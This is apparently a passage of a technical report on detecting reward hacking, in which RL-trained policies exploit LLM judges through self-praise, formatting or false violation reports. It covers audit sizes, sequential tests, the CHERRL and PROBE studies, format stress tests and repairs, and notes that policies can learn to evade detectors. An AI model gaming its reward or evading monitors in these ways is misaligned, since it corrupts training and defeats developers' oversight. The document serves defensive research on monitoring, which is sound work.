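Developers may need to see only one example of a new exploit, which takes far fewer labels than a precise estimate. If a share p of outputs contains the exploit, n random audits miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once therefore requires ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) audits, rounded up. The last column of the table assumes 256 outputs per training step, as in Lyu and colleagues' runs, with 1% audited at random.

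| Share of outputs with the exploit | Audits for a 95% chance of seeing one | Training steps at a 1% audit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 23 |
| 1% | 299 | 117 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,170 |

A small audit that finds no errors is only weak reassurance. If the 80 trusted audits in the opening example had found none, the error rate could still have been as high as 3.7%, or nearly 300 bad outputs among the 8,000.

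A policy needs repeated rewards to learn an exploit, so auditors get repeated chances to find it. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, the judge had rewarded each exploited pattern between 234 and 804 times before the exploitation event. A 1% audit would draw about 2 of 234 such outputs, with about a 10% chance of missing all of them, or about 8 of 804, with about a 0.03% chance. Lyu and colleagues ran no audits, so these figures are calculated from their counts. They assume that outputs are drawn uniformly and that human labels are correct and immediate.

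The audit would cost little. Auditing one per cent of the 256 outputs at each step would require about 770 labels over a 300-step run, or at least about $770 at Lambert's price of a dollar or more per label. The policies were small and the runs short, so a larger run could produce very different counts.

The warning could still come late. At the start of one run, the judge rewarded "{" about 4.3 times per step. At that rate, a 1% audit would draw one example about every 23 steps, and the exploitation event came at step 40. Examples become more frequent as the exploit spreads, so many of the draws would come shortly before the event. People also have to return their labels and realise that the error is part of a pattern. If they wrongly reject 2% of good outputs, two or three real exploits could easily go unnoticed among the false alarms.

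Auditing mostly outputs that the judge accepted would help, because only those earn reward. On Lyu and colleagues' hard problems, the judges at first accepted about 21% of answers. The same number of audits would then cover nearly 5% of the accepted answers and include about 11 to 38 exploits instead of 2 to 8. The advantage would shrink as the judge accepted more of the policy's answers. The developers would also need to audit at least a small share of rejected outputs if they wanted to estimate the judge's overall error rate, which includes rejections of good outputs.

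### When the policy keeps changing

AAELI's guarantee assumes that items are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and Gao and colleagues leave distribution shift to future work. A policy in training breaks this assumption at every update. Each audited output still gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate at that moment, but a running average mixes old and new rates, as pooled labels from several retraining rounds do. AAELI's intervals also lose their guarantee, because the bets used to construct them are fair only if the candidate rate is correct at every step.

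Measuring the judge once and correcting its later verdicts doesn't solve the problem. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that such corrections typically assume that the test data resemble the calibration data. The paper makes the weaker assumption that the judge's error rates on good outputs and on bad outputs are the same in both datasets. But reinforcement learning can change which kinds of bad output the policy writes, and so change the false-positive rate.

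Suppose the developers find that the judge accepts 98% of good outputs and 5% of bad ones. If it later accepts 70% of all outputs, the corrected estimate of the share that are good is (0.70 − 0.05)/(0.98 − 0.05), or about 70%. But if the policy has since learned an exploit that raises the false-positive rate to 40%, only about 52% are good.

Developers can restore a fixed distribution by auditing saved checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a fixed policy, so if developers sample its outputs on a fixed mix of prompts, AAELI's assumption holds for that checkpoint. Auditing 100 outputs every 25 steps would take 1,200 labels over a 300-step run. Each checkpoint's estimate would be imprecise, since 5 errors in 100 audits give an exact 95% interval of 1.6% to 11.3%. Audits from earlier checkpoints can still help predict m, because outdated predictions don't bias the estimate. But, as with retraining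 every 25 steps, the policy could learn an exploit between checkpoints.

Sequential tests can handle a changing policy if the developers want an alarm rather than an estimate. The gambler from the earlier example can test the claim that the error rate never exceeds 2%. If the rate varies but stays below 2%, the bets lose money on average, so the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is still at most 5%. Li's monitor uses such one-sided tests to check whether quality has fallen below a fixed bar.

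However, early losses can delay the alarm. While the true rate is exactly 2%, the gambler's money typically shrinks by about 6.6% per audit. If the rate rises to 10% after 300 audits, the gambler needs about 280 more audits to reach 20 dollars, compared with 36 for a gambler who starts at that moment. Li reduces such losses by adjusting the bet size to past results. One can also start a new gambler at every checkpoint. With 12 checkpoints, raising the threshold to 240 dollars keeps the total chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, and a new gambler would need about 66 audits to reach that threshold at the 10% rate.

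Li's experiments also show why one test for the whole stream is not enough. The experiments simulated a fall in quality in a single topic, of a kind the cheap judge could not detect. Tests that pooled all topics never detected a mild fall, even when a stronger judge checked 30% of items. Separate tests for each topic detected it at the same budgets. In a divided pipeline, prompts that the policy rarely solves should probably have their own test, since exploits tend to start there. Running more tests requires a higher threshold for each. With ten groups, each threshold would be 200 dollars instead of 20, and reaching it at the same growth rate would take about 77% more audits.

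The audit rate can respond to the evidence too. In one version of Li's monitor, the chance of a check is

floor + (1 − floor) × (money/threshold),

with the last fraction capped at 1. With a floor of 5%, the chance rises to about 52% when the gambler is halfway to the threshold. The test remains valid because the chance depends only on past results. This version cost 21% to 28% as much as having the strong judge check everything, but it was slower to detect problems, and on the faintest changes it did no better than a fixed rate. A language model did the checking in those experiments. With people, the developers would need reviewers who could take on ten times the work at short notice.

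Li's main proposal is a monitor for a different kind of change, when the company that runs the judge updates it without notice. The monitor keeps a fixed set of human-labelled items and regularly has the current judge score them again. Only a change in the judge can affect those scores. In Li's tests, this detected a silent switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs. The monitor would not detect router drift, because the judge can score the old items as before while the policy learns to exploit it with new ones. But it would help explain an alarm from the random audits. If the judge's error rate rises on new outputs while its scores on the fixed items stay the same, the likely cause is a change in what the policy writes.

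## Recognising judge exploitation from a small set of human checks

A higher error rate on new outputs doesn't prove that the policy is exploiting the judge. Every judge makes ordinary mistakes, and people will find more of them if the prompts get harder or an audit draws an unlucky sample. The difference between ordinary and exploited errors matters because exploited errors tend to grow with further training.

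As a made-up example, suppose people check 200 random answers from step 50 of a run and another 200 from step 150, on the same mix of prompts.

| | Step 50 | Step 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepts | 120 | 136 |
| Answers people accept | 118 | 117 |
| Judge accepts, people reject | 6 | 22 |
| Judge rejects, people accept | 4 | 3 |
| Wrongly accepted answers that end by praising themselves | 1 | 17 |

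Disagreement between the judge and the human checkers rises from 5% to 12.5%. All of the increase comes from answers the judge wrongly accepts, and most of those at step 150 share a feature that was rare before. The judge's acceptance rate rises by eight points, while people accept about as many answers as before.

Any one of these changes could have a cause other than exploitation, but all four together are much harder to explain without it. If the policy starts to write good answers in an unusual form, disagreement may rise, but mainly because the judge wrongly rejects them. Harder prompts can produce more wrong acceptances because there are more bad answers to accept, but the judge's overall acceptance rate would then normally fall. The errors would also tend to have little in common, like the 55 different wrong programs in Zhang's coding experiment. A cluster of similar errors may come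 from an old weakness in the judge that the policy isn't exploiting, and successful training also raises the score.

### Why the overall error rate is an expensive signal

Suppose developers know that the judge's normal error rate is 5%, and they want to detect a rise to 8%. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of noticing a real rise. In the usual normal approximation, these choices correspond to the multipliers 1.645 and 0.842, and the number of random audits needed is

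n = [(1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 × √(0.08 × 0.92)) / 0.03]² ≈ 383.

At five audits per step, this takes about 77 steps, and some of the exploits in Lyu and colleagues' runs were rising sharply by step 40. The calculation also applies only if the developers already know the 5%. If they have to estimate it from an earlier sample of the same size, each sample needs about 830 audits.

A rise in errors takes far fewer audits to detect when it is concentrated in one kind of output. Suppose that kind makes up a tenth of all outputs and its error rate has gone from 5% to 35%, which accounts for the whole rise. Twelve audits of that kind are then enough, because three or more errors would turn up about 2% of the time at the old rate and 85% of the time at the new one. A uniform random audit needs about 120 draws to include twelve outputs of that kind. If the developers have to watch ten such kinds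 at once, they need a stricter rule, such as five errors in 18 audits per kind. That takes about 180 draws, still less than half of 383.

These figures assume that the developers chose the kinds before seeing the labels. Anyone who searches 22 errors for a common feature will probably find one, so a pattern discovered that way needs confirming on new outputs.

### CHERRL: a judge with a known bias

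In most training runs, nobody knows exactly when exploitation began, which makes it hard to test a method for detecting it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gets around this with CHERRL, a training environment whose judge has a deliberate bias. One judge scores each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. A second judge looks for one irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. The policy's reward is

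clean score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, 0 if not).

The policy was Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO, and both judges used Qwen3.5-27B. CHERRL tested bonuses for four features: particular words, friendly closing phrases, self-praise and a fixed format. Each bonus was tested on two training datasets, one of general instructions and one of health questions. In six of the eight combinations, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, and the reward kept climbing while the clean score levelled off or fell. With a bonus for self-praise, training on health questions lowered the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1. The same training without a bonus raised it to 47.4.

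The team dated the onset to the first step at which two smoothed measures had both passed their thresholds: the average gap between the reward and the clean score, and the share of top-scoring outputs with the feature. They repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds, took the most common step as the onset, and reported the earliest and latest as a range. The bonus is the only difference between the two scores, so the gap is half the share of outputs that earn it. The lowest gap threshold, 0.08, is therefore reached when 16% of outputs earn the bonus. This means the onset marks when the feature became common rather than when quality began to fall.

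The team built a detection agent to find these dates without the hidden scores. The agent is a language model with tools for searching and analysing training logs, and it is given the prompts, outputs, training steps, total rewards and rubrics. It compares early and late outputs, picks out a feature the policy may be exploiting, counts how often that feature appears at several checkpoints, and then examines more closely the stretch of training where it becomes common.

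| Bias and dataset | Onset (range) | Agent's date | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing phrases, health | 68 (68–79) | 75 | +7 |
| Particular words, health | 91 (91–95) | 86 | −5 |
| Particular words, instructions | 116 (115–161) | 132 | +16 |
| Fixed format, instructions | 301 (301–443) | 383 | +82 |
| Self-praise, health | 460 (460–466) | 454 | −6 |
| Self-praise, instructions | 478 (478–492) | 482 | +4 |

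The best version of the agent, shown here, placed four of the six dates within the range and missed the other two by five or six steps. Its largest error came in the run where the format spread gradually and the onset was hard to define. Analysing a run cost about five cents. Two simpler monitors, which examined sampled outputs from one step at a time, detected nothing in three of the six runs. General coding agents noticed exploitation in every run but sometimes misdated it, once by 302 steps.

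These results measure how well the agent can date exploitation afterwards, not how quickly it would raise an alarm. The agent had the complete log each time, including the late outputs in which the feature was obvious. At step 80 of the run with closing phrases, it would have had much less evidence. The experiment also gives no false-alarm rate, because all six test runs contained exploitation. A natural first step towards measuring one would have been to test the agent on the two runs in which the policy never learned to exploit the bonus.

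An agent can date an exploit correctly and still misdiagnose it. A version of the agent using another model dated the exploit in the health run with self-praise to within one step but described it as a format template. A developer who used that description to choose which outputs people should read might choose the wrong ones.

### Why logs still need human labels

Developers can learn from logs that a closing phrase became common as rewards rose, but not whether the answers with that phrase are worse. The phrase is worthless by design in CHERRL, but in an ordinary run headings or a friendlier tone might be a real improvement, so people have to read some of the outputs. CHERRL's injected bonus was also large, half the value of a perfect clean score. In the health run where the bonus was for particular words, reducing it to 0.3 delayed the onset of exploitation from step 91 to step 133. Natural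 biases may be weaker still, and several can be present at once.

The clean score has limits too, since it comes from a language model. Two of the paper's authors scored outputs from 24 sampled steps and differed from the clean judge by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is reasonably close, but an exploit that inflated both the clean score and the reward would not show up in the gap between them.

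The paper recommends that human auditors use the agent's search strategy, which is to pick a suspicious feature, count how often it appears at widely spaced checkpoints, and then read more outputs from the period when it was spreading. In an exploratory test, an agent that mainly compared the first and last checkpoints dated the onset at step 631 instead of step 116. So a team that can collect 100 human labels should spread them over several checkpoints instead of using them all on the newest outputs.

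### PROBE: a judge that reported too many violations

In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found a serious judge error in their own training loop. Their policy, a Qwen3-4B model, plays the customer of a flight-booking assistant and tries to make the assistant break the company's rules. The assistant is a larger model that stays fixed during training. The policy earns reward for each violation found, so the harmful error is a false report of a violation, the counterpart of wrongly accepting a bad answer.

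Programs checked 16 of the 20 rules. A language-model judge contributed to the verdict on the other four, which required the assistant to get explicit confirmation before booking or changing anything, keep internal pricing secret, mention premium options and suggest return tickets.

Two annotators labelled 208 cases under these four rules and disagreed on one. For the other 207, their labels compare with the judge's as follows.

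| | People: violation | People: no violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: violation | 38 | 121 | 159 |
| Judge: no violation | 4 | 44 | 48 |
| Total | 42 | 165 | 207 |

The judge missed few real violations, but only 24% of its reports were correct. It agreed with people on 39.6% of cases, compared with about 34% expected by chance, given that the judge reported violations in 77% of cases and people did in 20%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.08, with a 95% interval that included zero.

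Before this study, the team had checked only whether the judge was consistent. Repeated calls gave the same label more than 90% of the time, but that didn't mean the labels were right, as with the GPT-4o judge that favoured headings and bullet points.

The table shows that the judge is inaccurate, but this isn't enough to show exploitation, because such a judge would also make many false reports about an untrained policy's conversations. The evidence of exploitation comes from comparing the judge's reports across checkpoints. For the policy trained with GRPO, reports of missing confirmation rose from 133 to 302, and a program that looked for bookings or changes without prior confirmation verified none of them. In 50 test conversations, the final GRPO policy ran 461 searches but held or booked a flight only nine times, so it rarely did anything that required confirmation.

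A policy trained with DPO under the same judge showed no such rise. This may be because GRPO's updates depend on the size of each reward, while DPO uses only the best and worst output in each group. But each method had only one main training run, so the difference could also be due to chance. The reward design probably made the problem worse. The confirmation rule had the highest severity weight, eight times that of the premium-option rule, yet none of the judge's reports under the confirmation rule in the human study were correct.

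A few targeted checks would have been enough to find this error. If people had read ten random reports of missing confirmation and rejected all ten, the developers could have concluded with 95% confidence that at most 26% of such reports were correct. They could then have repeated the check at a later checkpoint, after the number of reports had doubled.

The study's main result would not have revealed the problem, because it is a count of how many of the 20 rules the policy got the assistant to break at least once. When Mishra and colleagues replaced the judge with programs for all 20 rules, the best policies' coverage fell only from 60% to 55%, and the ranking of methods stayed the same. The false reports had added one rule to the count, no matter how often the judge repeated them.

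### Changing the format to test the judge

Another approach is to change an output and have the judge score it again. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, do this in two ways. In the format test, a program removes headings or turns paragraphs into bullet points while keeping the meaning. In the content test, it paraphrases the text or extracts the main information while keeping the format. Averaged over five versions each, the drops in score are Δ_format and Δ_content, and the test statistic is

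G = Δ_format / (Δ_format + Δ_content + a small constant).

A G above 0.6 suggests that the score depends too much on format. In one of the paper's examples of a good answer, the drops are 0.08 and 0.15, so G is about 0.35. In its example of an exploit, the drops are 0.31 and −0.12, the second being negative because the judge preferred the versions with changed content. The formula gives 1.63 for these values, but the paper puts G between 0 and 1, so the formula as written must omit a step for handling negative values.

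The full system combines this test with two other detectors, one that tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and people's, and one that looks for correct answers with invalid reasoning. On 1,200 human-labelled examples, the paper reports an overall precision of 74.2% (the share of flagged outputs that people also considered exploitative) and a recall of 78.6% (the share of exploitative outputs that the system flagged). However, these figures are identical to those for summaries judged by GPT-4, and every other combination of task and judge did worse. So the 71.7% precision and 75.2% recall reported elsewhere in the paper for the full system are probably closer to the true overall performance.

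The paper also reports 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall on games and simulated robots. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, an earlier paper by the same team (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), gives the same figures for six other detectors, none of which works by changing the input and scoring it again. The figures are therefore little evidence of how well the stress test works.

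Precision would also be much lower early in an exploit, when few outputs are exploitative. About 17% of the labelled outputs were exploitative, and the detector's false-positive rate in the paper was 6.2%. If only 1% of outputs were exploitative, the same error rates would give a precision of about 11%, so nearly nine in ten flags would be false. The detector could still help people choose what to read, but an automatic penalty for flagged outputs would mostly affect ordinary ones.

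The format test does badly on exploits unrelated to format. It caught 76% of format exploits but only 14% of confident false claims, 12% of flattering agreement and 18% of invented citations. Tracking the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores caught 67% to 71% of those three kinds. According to the paper, monitoring needs no new human labels after an initial calibration, but measuring how well a judge agrees with people on new outputs requires new human scores. Detecting exploits like these therefore seems to depend mostly on human checks.

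### What to do after an alarm

The most direct response is to reroute the suspicious cluster to human checkers, but this soon requires a lot of labelling if the exploit has already spread. If it makes up 20% of 256 outputs per step, people have to label about 51 of them each step, or more than 5,000 over 100 steps. Blocking one exploit can also lead the policy to another, as in Lyu and colleagues' experiments. Rerouting is therefore most useful as a temporary measure, and the random audits of everything else need to continue.

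Repairing the judge is a longer-term solution. Where a rule is precise enough, a program can check it instead of the judge, as in the rescoring of PROBE. Otherwise, developers can rewrite the judge's instructions or retrain it on the new human labels. They should then test it on saved exploits and on good outputs that share the exploited feature. If that feature is bullet points, for example, the repaired judge might reject every answer that has them, including good ones.

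Mishra and colleagues also suggest correcting the reward using the judge's measured error rates, though a new exploit would make those rates outdated.

Adjusting the judge's scores is an easier repair, but it doesn't remove an exploit. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested judges that give a probability that an answer is correct. When they moved a judge to a new task, rescaling its probabilities with 16 human labels from that task did harm in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for a correction fitted on another task. But this kind of rescaling preserves the order of the scores. If the judge gives an exploit 0.9 and an honest answer 0.7, rescaling might change them to 0.6 and 0.55, and GRPO would still favour the exploit. Rescaling could help a router that sends outputs to people when the judge's probability is below a fixed threshold, though Afrin and Shihab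 didn't train a policy against their judges.

If the exploit has spread widely, the developers can also return to an earlier copy of the policy, which worked well in Wolf and colleagues' repeated training. The estimated onset helps them choose a copy, but they should pick one from well before it. In CHERRL's run with particular words in general instructions, the agent dated the onset 16 steps late, so a copy saved just before that date could already have learned the exploit. Even the exact onset would be too late for a clean restart, because by CHERRL's definition at least 15% of the top-scoring outputs have the feature by then. The developers also have to repair the judge or change the router before they resume training.

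The remaining option is to penalise suspicious outputs automatically. Depending on the type of exploit, Akter and colleagues cut the scores of flagged outputs by 20%, switched between judges or filtered the training data. Together, these raised the policy's win rate with human raters from 52.1% to 60.4%. But at a precision of about 72%, more than a quarter of the flagged outputs would be false alarms. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reports that a policy trained against a detector can learn to avoid detection, which is a good reason to keep some human audits out of the reward.

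The test labels set aside in the retraining cycle could serve this purpose, as long as nobody later uses them to correct rewards or retrain the judge.

### When people make the same mistake

All of these methods treat the human label as correct, but confident wording and neat formatting can mislead people as well as judges. In Akter and colleagues' experiments, the detector raised an alarm a median of three checkpoints before human raters began to prefer the policy's outputs less than half the time. A team that waited for an obvious fall in human ratings would have trained on the exploit for longer.

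High agreement between annotators doesn't rule out shared mistakes. PROBE's two annotators agreed almost perfectly, but both were co-authors and may have read the rules the same way. Five of CHERRL's authors checked 120 answers for an exploited feature, and at least four of them agreed on 101 answers. They had a definition of the feature and had practised on examples, whereas an ordinary auditor wouldn't know which feature to look for and might just see a well-organised answer.

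Even a constant level of human error makes exploitation harder to detect. Suppose people miss 30% of the judge's errors and wrongly disagree with 2% of its correct verdicts. A rise in the judge's true error rate from 5% to 8% then looks like a rise from 5.4% to 7.4%, and detecting it takes about 840 audits instead of 383.

It would be worse if people missed more errors as the policy's writing became more polished. If the true error rate rose from 5% to 8% while the share of errors that people missed rose from 30% to 60%, the measured rate would fall from 5.4% to 5.0%, and the judge would appear to be improving. Adding annotators, like adding AI judges, helps little if the same polish fools them all.

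Developers can measure how often human checkers miss wrong answers by mixing in answers they know to be wrong, written in the policy's current style. If people accept 9 of 30, the estimated miss rate is 30%, with a 95% interval of about 15% to 49%. These answers have to come from tasks with reliable solutions, and developers need to replace them as the policy's style changes.

They can also give human checkers more than the answer itself, such as a reference solution, a source to check or the log of what an assistant did. PROBE's false reports of missing confirmation are much easier to spot in a log that contains no booking. For open-ended writing, the checkers could label some outputs as written and others as plain text, without headings or bullet points. If they reject clearly more of the plain-text outputs, the formatting is probably influencing them too.
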